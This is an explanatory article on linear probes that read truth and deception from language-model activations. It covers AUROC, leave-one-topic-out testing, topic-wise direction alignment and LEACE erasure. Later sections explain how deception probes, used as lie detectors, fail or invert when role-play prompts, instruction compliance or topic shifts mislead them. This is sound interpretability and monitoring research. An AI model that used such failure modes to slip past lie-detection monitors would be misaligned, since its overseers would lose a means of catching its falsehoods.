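# Single-direction and multi-dimensional encoding of concepts in language models, and why probes can fail on new topics

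## What is a probe, and what does testing on a held-out topic add?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The property might be whether a statement is true or whether an answer is deceptive. Researchers train the probe on labeled examples, then test it on new ones. A good score on the new examples is evidence that the model's internal state carries information about the property, which matters for catching falsehoods without trusting the model's output. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on whether the new examples cover the same topics as the training data.

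### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has an attention mechanism, which carries information from one token position to another, and a small neural network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it received instead of replacing them (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024, *Truth is Universal*).

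x(after layer l) = x(before layer l) + output of layer l

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. A researcher has to choose which activations to probe.

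Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an experiment to narrow down which activations to probe for truth. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt whose last statement placed Toronto in Canada, and saved the activations. Then they changed Toronto to Chicago, which makes the statement false, and copied the saved activations into the new run one at a time. Copying the activations at the city's name or at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". So did copying those at the end of the statement, over its last word and the full stop. Bürger and colleagues therefore read the activation at the statement's final token. They used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B because the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart there.

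### A running example

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a dataset of true and false sentences, such as the true sentence "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", that later researchers have reused many times. It has 6,084 sentences on six topics, including 1,458 about cities, 930 about chemical elements and 1,008 about animals. For these three topics, Azaria and Mitchell started from tables of facts. They made a true sentence by pairing an entry with its own property (hydrogen has atomic number 1) and a false one by taking the property from another row (hydrogen has atomic number 34).

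A topic is the subject matter of a statement, and a domain is a wider grouping, such as a whole dataset or a kind of task.

Random substitution is an easy way to make false statements with clear labels. But Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, object that it produces falsehoods nobody would say, such as that a zebra gets around by flying. They also note that some properties have very few possible values. An element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, whereas a city can be in any of many countries.

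### How researchers train a linear probe

Write x for the activation of a statement. A linear probe has a weight for each coordinate of x, which together form a vector w, and one further number b, the bias. Its score is

score = w·x + b

where w·x means: multiply each coordinate by its weight and add up the results. If the score is above zero the probe labels the statement true, otherwise false. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. The score measures how far along that direction the activation lies, and b fixes where zero falls.

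Logistic regression is the commonest way to find w and b. It converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so that a score of 0 gives p = 0.5 and a large positive score gives p close to 1. With a label y of 1 for true and 0 for false, the penalty on each training statement is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is small when the probe gives the right label a high probability. A computer then adjusts w and b until the average penalty stops falling. In code this is tiny: the linear probe printed in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) consists of a single linear layer and a sigmoid.

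Difference in means needs no such search. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false ones to get μ⁻, and set

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The bias is a separate choice. Setting b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2 places zero halfway between the two averages. Marks and Tegmark centred their data and used no bias, while Bürger and colleagues fitted one by logistic regression on the projected activations.

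Difference in means and logistic regression can return quite different directions from the same data, as Marks and Tegmark point out. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and truth adds (1, 0) while falsehood adds (−1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as sentence length, adds s·(1, 1), where s varies widely and averages zero among both true and false statements. Difference in means gives w = (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth moves activations, but the score along it also varies with s. Logistic regression gives a direction close to (1, −1), because there the unrelated feature cancels (s − s = 0) and the labels separate perfectly. Logistic regression therefore classifies this data better, but its direction is a less accurate description of how the model encodes truth.

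Probes that classify statements about equally well can have directions that differ greatly in their effect on the model. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They measured how far this moved the model towards treating the false statements as true, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full conversion). The difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were close, at 0.58 and 0.55.

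### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements the probe labels correctly. When half the statements are true, guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends on both the direction w and the threshold, so a probe can rank statements well and still have low accuracy because its threshold is in the wrong place.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) drew random directions in the activations at every layer of six models and used them to separate test-like prompts from ordinary ones. The AUROC stayed near 0.5 throughout.

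Azaria and Mitchell's results show how accuracy and AUROC can differ. They tested their probe on 245 sentences generated by the model OPT-6.7B. With last-layer activations, AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy was 62%, not much better than guessing, because the probe classified too many sentences as true. They then used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, a probability of about 0.87 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

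A change of topic can shift all of a probe's scores by a similar amount, which can lower its accuracy without changing its AUROC within the topic. For example, a probe might give true city statements a score of 1 and false ones −1, but give true element statements 6 and false ones 4. With the threshold at zero, it classifies every element statement as true, for an accuracy of 50%. Its AUROC within the element topic is still 1, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. If we pool equal numbers of statements from both topics, the AUROC falls to 0.75, because false element statements score higher than true city statements. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which tests probes on 29 datasets by leaving out one at a time, therefore reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, the average AUROC within datasets and the pooled AUROC.

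Unlike a probe with an AUROC near 0.5, one with an AUROC well below 0.5 still carries information about the label, but it tends to give false statements higher scores than true ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on a special kind of lying scored about 0.28 on a group of other truth datasets. Reversing the sign of w would raise its score to about 0.72.

### The linear representation hypothesis

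The use of linear probes is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak form, which covers some of them. They argue that the claim becomes testable only when someone specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

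A successful linear probe shows that a concept is linearly separable, but *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out, in discussing image models, that linear separability does not guarantee a consistent direction for the concept. Whether one direction works for every topic (rank-one encoding) is a further question.

### Two ways to split the data

To test a probe on the statements about cities, elements and animals, researchers usually shuffle them all together, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. When Marks and Tegmark tested within a single dataset, they trained on a random 80% of it; *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used 70%. No test statement appears in the training set, but the training set contains similar statements on the same topic, usually in the same sentence template. The resulting in-distribution accuracy measures only how well the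 probe labels new statements of the kinds it was trained on.

A leave-one-topic-out test is stricter. The researcher trains the probe on cities and elements and tests it on animals, then repeats the process with each of the other topics held out. This tests whether what the probe learned about truth on some topics also holds on a topic that wasn't in its training data. Azaria and Mitchell chose this design so that the probe would have to pick up the model's internal "belief", as they put it, and could not succeed just by learning how information in a given topic must line up to count as true.

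The element statements show what such a shortcut might look like. Most elements are solids, and a false statement about a solid element's standard state must say "liquid" or "gas", because it has to name a different value from the true one. Statements that say "solid" are therefore more likely to be true. A probe that learned this pattern would gain accuracy on new element statements under a random split, but not on statements about cities.

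When labels are unevenly spread over topics, a probe can predict the label from the topic alone. *CG-Probes* (2026), which studies probes that grade hospital patients' queries, gives the example of queries about liver metastases and queries about parking. These are so easy to tell apart that a probe could predict the grade from the topic without detecting the quality it is supposed to measure. To address this, the paper pairs each query with a higher-grade variant on the same topic and puts each cluster of topics wholly into training, validation or evaluation. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes the same problem in essays by language learners, where the exam question often fixes both the topic and the expected level of proficiency. A probe can still learn this shortcut when a whole collection of essays is withheld from training, but relying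 on it lowers the probe's score on the withheld essays.

For the running example, Azaria and Mitchell report the following accuracies on the held-out topic, each measured at the layer with the highest average accuracy for that model.

| Topic left out | Llama 2-7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 81% |
| Chemical elements | 69% | 62% |
| Animals | 78% | 61% |

Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their results were within two percentage points of every figure here. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, so the table provides no direct evidence about directions. It does show how much results on individual topics can differ from the average.

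A low score on a left-out topic is also hard to interpret, because the cause may be the model rather than the probe. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the models had been trained on less text about elements and animals than about cities, in which case no probe could do well on those topics, whatever its training data. To check this, one can train a second probe on the difficult topic itself. Marks and Tegmark made a similar comparison, using a logistic regression fitted to the test set. If the second probe does well where the first one fails, the activations contain the information and the first probe failed to detect it.

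Probes often transfer to a new topic. When Bürger and colleagues trained linear probes on plain and negated statements from five of six topics, logistic regression averaged 94.6% accuracy on the topic left out and difference in means averaged 92.2%. Other probes lose accuracy outside their training data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for measuring truthfulness, and its accuracy fell to about 50% on some other datasets.

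In one experiment, Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions that carried most of the truth information shared across topics from the training activations, then trained a new probe on statements about cities. The probe could still linearly separate true and false city statements, but it failed on other topics. The same probe can therefore be near perfect on a random split and near chance on a topic it has not seen, and testing only on the random split would not reveal the failure.

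## What does it mean for a concept to lie along one direction or several?

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label uses only one direction, its weight vector w, however the model encodes the concept. Moving an activation at right angles to w does not change the probe's score. High accuracy therefore shows that some direction separates the examples, but not how many directions the model uses to encode the concept.

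Suppose activations have two coordinates. True statements about cities lie close to (1, 0) and false ones close to (−1, 0), while true statements about elements lie close to (0, 1) and false ones close to (0, −1). Truth varies along the first coordinate for cities and along the second for elements. A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = 0 separates true from false statements on both topics, because every true one scores about 1 and every false one about −1. But a probe trained only on cities would have w = (1, 0) and score every element statement close to 0, so its accuracy on elements would be close to chance.

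### The matrix of topic-wise differences

To count directions in a useful sense, we have to compare topics. For topic k, take the difference in means using only that topic's statements:

Δ_k = μ_k⁺ − μ_k⁻

This is the topic-wise difference. Because both averages come from the same topic, anything that shifts all of the topic's activations equally cancels out. With K topics, the differences form the rows of a matrix D. The rank of D is the smallest number of directions needed to build every row by scaling and adding.

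If all the rows are parallel, the rank is one and the concept is encoded along the same single direction in every topic. The rows can still differ in length, since truth may move activations further in one topic than in another. If the rows point in several independent directions, the encoding is multi-dimensional. In the example above, the rows are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the rank is two even though one probe classifies everything correctly.

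The alignment score compares two topics at a time. It is the cosine of the angle between their differences:

cos(Δ_j, Δ_k) = Δ_j·Δ_k / (‖Δ_j‖ ‖Δ_k‖)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. The score is 1 for parallel differences, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The last case matters because a matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (−2, 0) also has rank one, although a probe trained on one topic would get the other exactly backwards. "Parallel" therefore has to mean pointing the same way.

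Brains can also encode the same concept along one direction with opposite signs. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a classifier on neural activity to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The classifier scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.32 for unchosen prey, which is reliably below chance. The paper attributes the low score to an inverted decoding axis.

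### When topics share only part of a concept

Topics can also share part of a concept and keep part to themselves. A simple model of this is

Δ_k = a·u + b·v_k

where u is a direction common to all topics, v_k is private to topic k, and all of these are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each difference has squared length a² + b². The dot product of two different topics is a², because only the shared parts overlap. The alignment score is therefore

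a² / (a² + b²)

We can also ask how much of the matrix a single direction can capture. The K differences have a total squared length of K(a² + b²). The table of dot products between them has a² + b² on the diagonal and a² everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is Ka² + b², which is the squared length along the best single direction. The share in that direction is

(Ka² + b²) / (K(a² + b²))

If a = 2, b = 6 and K = 9, the alignment score is 4/40 = 0.1. The best direction holds 72/360 = 20% of the squared length, and the other eight hold 10% each. The rank is nine, but it would still be nine if b were 0.01, because any nonzero private part makes the rows independent. For real data, the alignment scores and the top direction's share of the squared length are therefore more informative than the rank.

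Topics can share a direction even when their alignment score is only 0.1. In this example, every difference has a component of length 2 along u. The best single direction is the average of the nine differences. Averaging partly cancels the parts specific to each topic, which leaves a direction at 45° to u. With 81 topics, the angle would shrink to about 18°.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) call the same cosine the "abstraction score" in *How are linear representations learned?*. They compare a difference across two contexts, such as the difference between squares and circles among red shapes and among blue ones. They split the two differences into a shared part and an interaction part that has opposite signs in the two contexts. If these parts are perpendicular, the cosine is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the squared length of the interaction part divided by that of the shared part. For any two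 of the nine topics above, the shared part has squared length 22 and the interaction part 18, which again gives a cosine of 0.1.

Yang and colleagues' theory also suggests why perfect alignment may be uncommon. They solved the course of training exactly for a simple linear network and found that the final cosine reaches 1 only if the interaction part is missing from the network's inputs or from the outputs it has to learn. In an image network they trained on pictures of 3D shapes, the cosine levelled off well below 1, whereas earlier theories had predicted perfect alignment at the end of training.

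They also prove that a higher cosine means fewer errors when a probe moves to a new context, if its scores there are roughly normally distributed and it gets a new threshold. The error rate also depends on the size of the new context's difference relative to the spread of the scores, so probes with the same cosine can transfer well in one case and poorly in another.

### Noise makes parallel differences look unrelated

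Researchers estimate the difference between the average activations of true and false statements in each topic from a limited number of statements, and the estimation errors bias the measured cosines between topics towards zero. Suppose truth shifts activations by the same vector in two topics, with a squared length of 40. Activations for individual statements vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. A researcher averages the activations of 100 true and 100 false statements per topic.

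Each coordinate of the measured difference then has an error with variance 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. That is small, but over 4,096 coordinates the errors add up to a squared length of about 82, twice that of the real difference. The errors in the two topics are independent, so they hardly change the dot product, which stays near 40. They do make both vectors longer:

measured cosine ≈ 40 / (40 + 82) ≈ 0.33

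The true value is 1. Noise has the same effect as the private directions v_k, because random errors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Nine truly parallel differences would have only about 40% of their measured squared length in the top direction. Repeating the measurement with new statements would not reveal the problem, since the result would vary by only about 0.015. To get a measured cosine of 0.9, the researcher would need about 1,850 statements per class in each topic, more than Azaria and Mitchell's dataset has for cities, elements or animals.

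*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in image embeddings, the vectors that vision models compute from pictures. When the researchers remove a strong difference between two groups' averages, estimation error leaves a remainder on new data. After they rescale the data to vary equally in all directions, the remainder's squared length grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples.

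The calculation above may greatly overstate the distortion, because real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. If the same unit noise affected only 100 directions, its squared length would be 2 and the measured cosine would be about 0.95. But without knowing how the noise is distributed, we can't tell whether a cosine of 0.33 reflects different directions or too few examples.

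A split-half estimate can check this by dividing each topic's statements into two random halves and computing the difference in each half. The errors in the halves are independent, so the dot product of the two estimates is close to the true squared length, here 40, instead of the inflated 122. Using these corrected lengths in the cosine formula gives a value near 1. Even without this correction, if two halves of the same topic align no better than halves of different topics, there is no evidence that the topics have different directions.

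A decoder can transfer well between two sets of stimuli even when the measured alignment between them is modest. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* measured how strongly individual neurons distinguished two contexts, using two separate sets of coloured stimuli. Early in learning, the neurons' preferences in one set did not predict their preferences in the other (correlation −0.15, not significant). After learning, the correlation was only 0.37, yet a decoder trained on one set worked reliably on the other.

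### Why one direction is enough to erase a binary label

Another way to count a concept's directions is to remove them until no linear probe can find the concept. For a binary label in pooled data, this count is never more than one. This follows from a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the concept-erasure method of the same name: a linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activations. The theorem applies to losses that are convex in the classifier's score, such as the one logistic regression uses.

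One half of the proof relies on the penalty being convex, which means that the average penalty over a class is at least as large as the penalty at the class's average score. Because the probe is linear, that average score is the score of the class's average activation. If true and false statements have the same average activation, they therefore have the same average score, and guessing that score for every statement does at least as well as the probe. For the other half, the paper shows that if a constant guess is the best logistic regression can do, the two average activations must be equal.

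The averages of two classes differ along only one direction, so removing that direction is enough. Many transformations do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction associated with the label, and reverses the rescaling.

In the earlier example of cities and elements, if all four kinds of statement are equally common, the average across both topics is (½, ½) for true statements and (−½, −½) for false ones. The difference is (1, 1), and erasing this direction leaves one coordinate, the position along (1, −1)/√2.

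| Statement | Activation before erasure | Remaining coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| True, about cities | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| False, about cities | (−1, 0) | −0.71 |
| True, about elements | (0, 1) | −0.71 |
| False, about elements | (0, −1) | 0.71 |

In the pooled data, half the true statements and half the false ones now sit at each of the two positions, so no probe can separate true from false. Within each topic, true and false statements are still perfectly separable, but the sign is opposite in the two topics, so a new probe trained on cities would have an AUROC of 1 on cities and 0 on elements.

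One-direction erasure therefore results from having two labels, and is not evidence about whether topics share a direction. He and colleagues prove more generally that when data fall into two groups, LEACE leaves a linear signal within at least one group unless the label differences in the two groups are parallel or one of them is zero. They tested this with four vision models on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes. After they erased one attribute from the pooled data, it was still detectable in all four models among people who had the same value of the other attribute.

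A single linear transformation can erase a label within every topic only if it removes every row of D, which means removing as many directions as the rank of D. The method of He and colleagues does this for two groups and removes up to two directions. Erasure can therefore measure the dimension that matters for transfer, but only if the researcher erases the label within each topic. This fits Bürger and colleagues' finding that statements about cities stayed linearly separable after the removal of the shared truth directions.

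One qualification to the theorem is that the pooled difference is the average of the topic-wise differences only when every topic has the same share of true statements. Otherwise it also contains part of the difference between the topics, so erasing it also removes information about the topic.

Second, equal averages do not rule out high accuracy. Suppose that 90% of true statements score 1 and the rest score −9, while 90% of false statements score −1 and the rest score 9. Both averages are 0, yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the statements correctly. Logistic regression would not find this probe, because its large errors on the other 10% give it a worse penalty than a constant guess. He and colleagues note the same limitation for AUROC.

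### Two mistaken inferences about dimension

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using labels. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether deception has a single direction. He trained probes on four Gemma 3 models that were told to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, then restricted the probes to the first few principal components.

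| Model size | First component | First 5 components | First 50 components | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.609 | 0.908 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 4B | 0.661 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 12B | 0.804 | 0.938 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 27B | 0.672 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The values are AUROCs. Kumar concludes from the low scores in the first column that the deception signal has several dimensions. The results do not show this, because the full linear probe in the last column also uses only one direction and is nearly perfect. They do show, as Kumar also says, that this direction differs from the direction of greatest variation.

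A rank-one concept can easily produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, truth moves activations along (1, 0) and sentence length varies widely along (1, 1). If this holds in every topic, truth has a single direction throughout, but the first principal component lies close to (1, 1). Variation in sentence length obscures truth along that component, so a probe restricted to it does badly. A probe that uses both components can read (1, −1) and separate true from false statements perfectly.

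Kumar also compared the variation along the principal components of differences between activations with the variation after randomly flipping the differences' signs. No component stood out, which he takes as evidence against a coherent subspace. But the test can hardly detect a shared direction, however strong, because differences that lie along one line still lie along it after their signs are flipped. The reported ratios for the first component, between 0.80 and 1.00, are what one would expect from such a test. Kumar's probes often failed to transfer between kinds of deception, which is better evidence against a universal direction.

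In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from similarly limited evidence. He argues that a single direction describes well how a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, separates reasoning from factual recall on the tasks he tested. On 400 prompts, a projection onto the difference in means reached an AUROC of 1.00, the same as a probe using all 1,024 coordinates.

The probe with 1,024 coordinates also projects onto a single direction, so its score cannot reveal any further dimensions. The matching scores show that difference in means and logistic regression work equally well on this data, but different kinds of reasoning or recall could still have different directions. In the cities and elements example, the difference in means separates the pooled data perfectly even though the differences in means within each topic are perpendicular.

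Nabi's data do not allow a comparison of reasoning and recall prompts from the same source, because no source contains both. All the reasoning prompts come from two collections of mathematics problems, and all the recall prompts come from two collections of trivia-style questions. A classifier that used only word frequencies separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.991. Nabi does not claim that the direction transfers beyond the tasks he studied.

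His comparison of two versions of the model gives another reason not to infer directions from AUROC. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the difference-in-means direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453 with the original direction, yet a newly trained probe still had an AUROC of 1.00.

### Concepts with more than two values

A concept with more than two values can need several directions even within one topic. Three class averages generally form a triangle, which needs two dimensions, and C averages span at most C − 1 dimensions. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) accordingly assigns a subspace of C − 1 dimensions to a concept with C values.

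*LEACE* compared two methods of erasing part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, using 18 categories such as noun and verb. The paper's own method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the directions it uses, removed 360 and still left some of the information. The number of dimensions removed can therefore depend more on the method than on the concept.

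Correlated features can also inflate the number of directions a concept seems to need. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language in which the verb "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals grammatical number, so removing every clue to number also requires removing the verb's identity. They therefore require that a concept's subspace hold all the information about the concept and nothing else, and that removing it leave other information intact. For the grammatical number of English verbs, the erasure method LEACE gave a one-dimensional subspace that held much of the relevant information. By changing activations along it, they could also control whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs. The same intervention did not work for grammatical gender in French.

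Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) looks for irreducible multi-dimensional features, which cannot be split into separate one-dimensional ones. It finds that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle needs two coordinates, and it can place Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line running from Monday to Sunday puts them at opposite ends. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months, such as finding the day four days after Friday.

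The circle's dimensions describe how the values of one concept relate to each other, which is different from the rank of D, which describes how a single contrast changes between topics. If a model represented days on the same circle in every context, the difference between Monday and Thursday would be the same vector everywhere.

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compare possible shapes for the representations of six concepts that each have many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They test ten methods of finding a concept's representation in four models. To test a method, they pick points from the shape it found, mix them into the model's activations and examine the text the model then writes. Points from a good representation of animals should make the model write about animals, and about many different ones.

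Affine subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents that need not pass through the origin) did better than single directions and subspaces that do pass through the origin. Appapogu and colleagues trace much of this advantage to the offset, the point from which the subspace starts, which they set to the average activation for the concept. The choice of directions mattered less, so the result is not clear evidence that the concepts need many dimensions. No method consistently did better than prompting the model.

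### Separating many groupings and generalising across conditions

Neuroscientists also distinguish between what a linear decoder can separate and what it can still separate under new conditions. Much of this work uses measures from Bernardi and colleagues (2020). *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains cross-condition generalisation using a triangle and a circle, each in red and in blue. A researcher trains a decoder to recognise the shape of red stimuli and then tests it on blue ones, which is a leave-one-topic-out test with colour as the topic.

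If the four activity patterns form a square, with shape along one side and colour along the other, the shape decoder transfers perfectly. A linear decoder can also separate the stimuli by colour. But no linear decoder can separate the red triangle and blue circle from the other two stimuli, because those two patterns sit at opposite corners.

If the four patterns instead form a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces, the extra dimension lets a linear decoder separate the stimuli by shape, by colour or by the mixed grouping that was impossible on the square. But opposite edges of a tetrahedron are perpendicular, so the difference between triangle and circle has an alignment score of 0 across the two colours. A decoder trained to tell the shapes apart on red stimuli therefore performs at chance on blue ones.

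*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies these measures to language models. In the task, a model responds to nonsense words with "left" or "right" and receives a reward. From time to time, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that has learned the hidden rule can correct its answers to every word after one mistake. If it has only learned a separate association for each word, it has to relearn them one by one.

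There are 35 ways to divide the task's eight conditions into two groups of four. For each division, Zeng and Wang measured how well a linear decoder separates the two groups, how well it generalises across conditions, and how parallel the coding directions are. When the models inferred the reversal, their activations had the more abstract geometry, with the hidden context and the individual words along separate directions. Further training on sequences from the task increased parallelism by about 33% and cross-condition generalisation by about 13%.

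## Why can a probe work on familiar topics and fail on a new one?

Five faults can make a probe that works on familiar topics fail on a new one. They can occur together, but each produces a different pattern of results when it occurs alone. The table applies to a new topic where half the statements are true.

| Fault | New examples on familiar topics | Accuracy on a new topic | AUROC within the new topic |
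|---|---|---|---|
| The topic predicts the label | High accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.5 within each topic | 50% | 0.5 |
| Something that accompanies the concept reverses | High | Below 50% | Below 0.5 |
| The probe has memorised its training examples | Chance, unless the test repeats words or other details from training | 50% | 0.5 |
| All scores on the new topic shift | High | As low as 50% | High |
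| The concept's direction changes with the topic | High, but lower with more training topics | Usually above 50%, but reduced | Usually above 0.5, but reduced |

### The topic predicts the label

Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements about cities, 90% of them true, and 1,000 about elements, 10% of them true. A probe that detects only the topic can label every city statement true and every element statement false, and it will be right 90% of the time. It will also be right about 90% of the time on a randomly held-out test set, because the test statements have the same imbalance. On a new topic, such as animals, it gives every statement the same label, so if half the statements are true, it is right half the time.

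The accuracy on each topic does not reveal the problem, since it is 90% for both cities and elements. Neither does the pooled AUROC, which is 0.90. But within either topic the AUROC is 0.5, because true and false statements get the same score.

Real probes can also mix the topic with the concept. Write m for the midpoint between a topic's true and false averages, and suppose truth adds the same difference Δ in both topics. The pooled difference in means is then

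μ⁺ − μ⁻ = Δ + (0.9 − 0.1)(m_cities − m_elements)

If the two topics are far apart, the second term dominates, and the probe mostly measures how similar a statement is to those about cities.

Other features of the examples can also reveal the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, both as themselves and in the role of characters such as a flat-earther. Every true answer followed an ordinary system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) and every false one followed a role-play prompt, so the prompt alone predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then made a second version of the dataset in which the true and false answers both followed the role-play prompt.

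One probe on Llama 3.3 70B was trained on answers that the model gave after instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Two other probes, trained on data in which the prompt did not predict the label, hardly changed (0.906 to 0.901 and 0.899 to 0.885). This fits the idea that the first probe relied on the prompt, but that alone would have lowered its AUROC only to 0.5.

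### Something that accompanies the concept reverses

A probe's AUROC can fall well below 0.5 when it relies on a feature that correlates with truth in the training data and with falsehood in the test data. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and its second is 3 for answers that follow instructions and −3 for those that don't. In the training data, the true answers follow instructions and the false ones don't, so the average activations are (1, 3) for true answers and (−1, −3) for false ones. The probe's direction is the difference between these means, w = (2, 6).

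In the test, true answers disobey and false ones obey, so a true answer at (1, −3) scores 2 − 18 = −16 and a false one at (−1, 3) scores −2 + 18 = 16. The probe ranks every false answer above every true one, although truth still moves activations in the same direction.

von Klinski and colleagues tested this directly. They gave a model a question such as "What is 7+6?" and asked for the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and so broke the instruction, while the wrong answer followed it. Eight of the nine existing probes they tested on Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. One of these, trained on plain true and false facts in a chat format, scored 0.105. But it scored 1.000 in another test, where earlier examples in the prompt had made the false answer more likely than the true one. A probe can therefore withstand one misleading feature and fail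 because of another.

A probe can also pass every available test and still fail. On Gemma 4, a probe based on asking the model whether it had just lied was nearly perfect in all three of the researchers' tests for misleading features, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play prompt. The researchers conclude that other misleading features probably remain to be found. Negated statements can also make a truth probe rank false statements above true ones.

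The reversal can depend on how the training instructions are worded. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) left out one instruction wording at a time, fitted a direction to the others, and checked whether it separated answers that complied with the left-out instruction from those that did not. Only two of the left-out wordings had enough answers of both kinds, and they gave opposite results at four of the five layers tested.

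A low AUROC does not always show a reversal. If two groups of activations lie far apart, almost any direction separates them, and which group scores higher is a matter of chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a transferred probe had AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.18 at two layers, both within the range the paper found for random directions. Random directions stayed near 0.5 in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, so this range has to be measured on the data being tested.

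### The probe has more dimensions than examples

Three points in a plane that do not lie on one line can have any combination of true and false labels, and a straight line will still separate the two classes. The same holds in more dimensions. To fit n examples exactly, a linear probe has to satisfy

w·x_i + b = y_i for i = 1, …, n

where y_i is 1 for true and −1 for false. With d coordinates there are d + 1 unknowns, namely the weights and the bias. If n is no larger than d + 1 and the equations are independent, a solution exists for every choice of labels. An activation in Llama 2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so a probe can perfectly separate up to 4,097 such examples whose labels come from coin flips. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset has only 1,458 statements about cities.

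Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the activations contain the concept. But a probe trained on random labels should perform at chance on new examples, even on familiar topics. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488.

Memorisation can still raise the score on a random split if the test examples repeat something from training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can do well by memorising word identities. Suppose we give each of 500 words a random label and collect activations from 20 sentences per word. A random split puts sentences with the same word into both the training and test sets, so the probe can learn each word's label and apply it to new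 sentences. It will fail on words it has not seen, and a new topic contains many of them.

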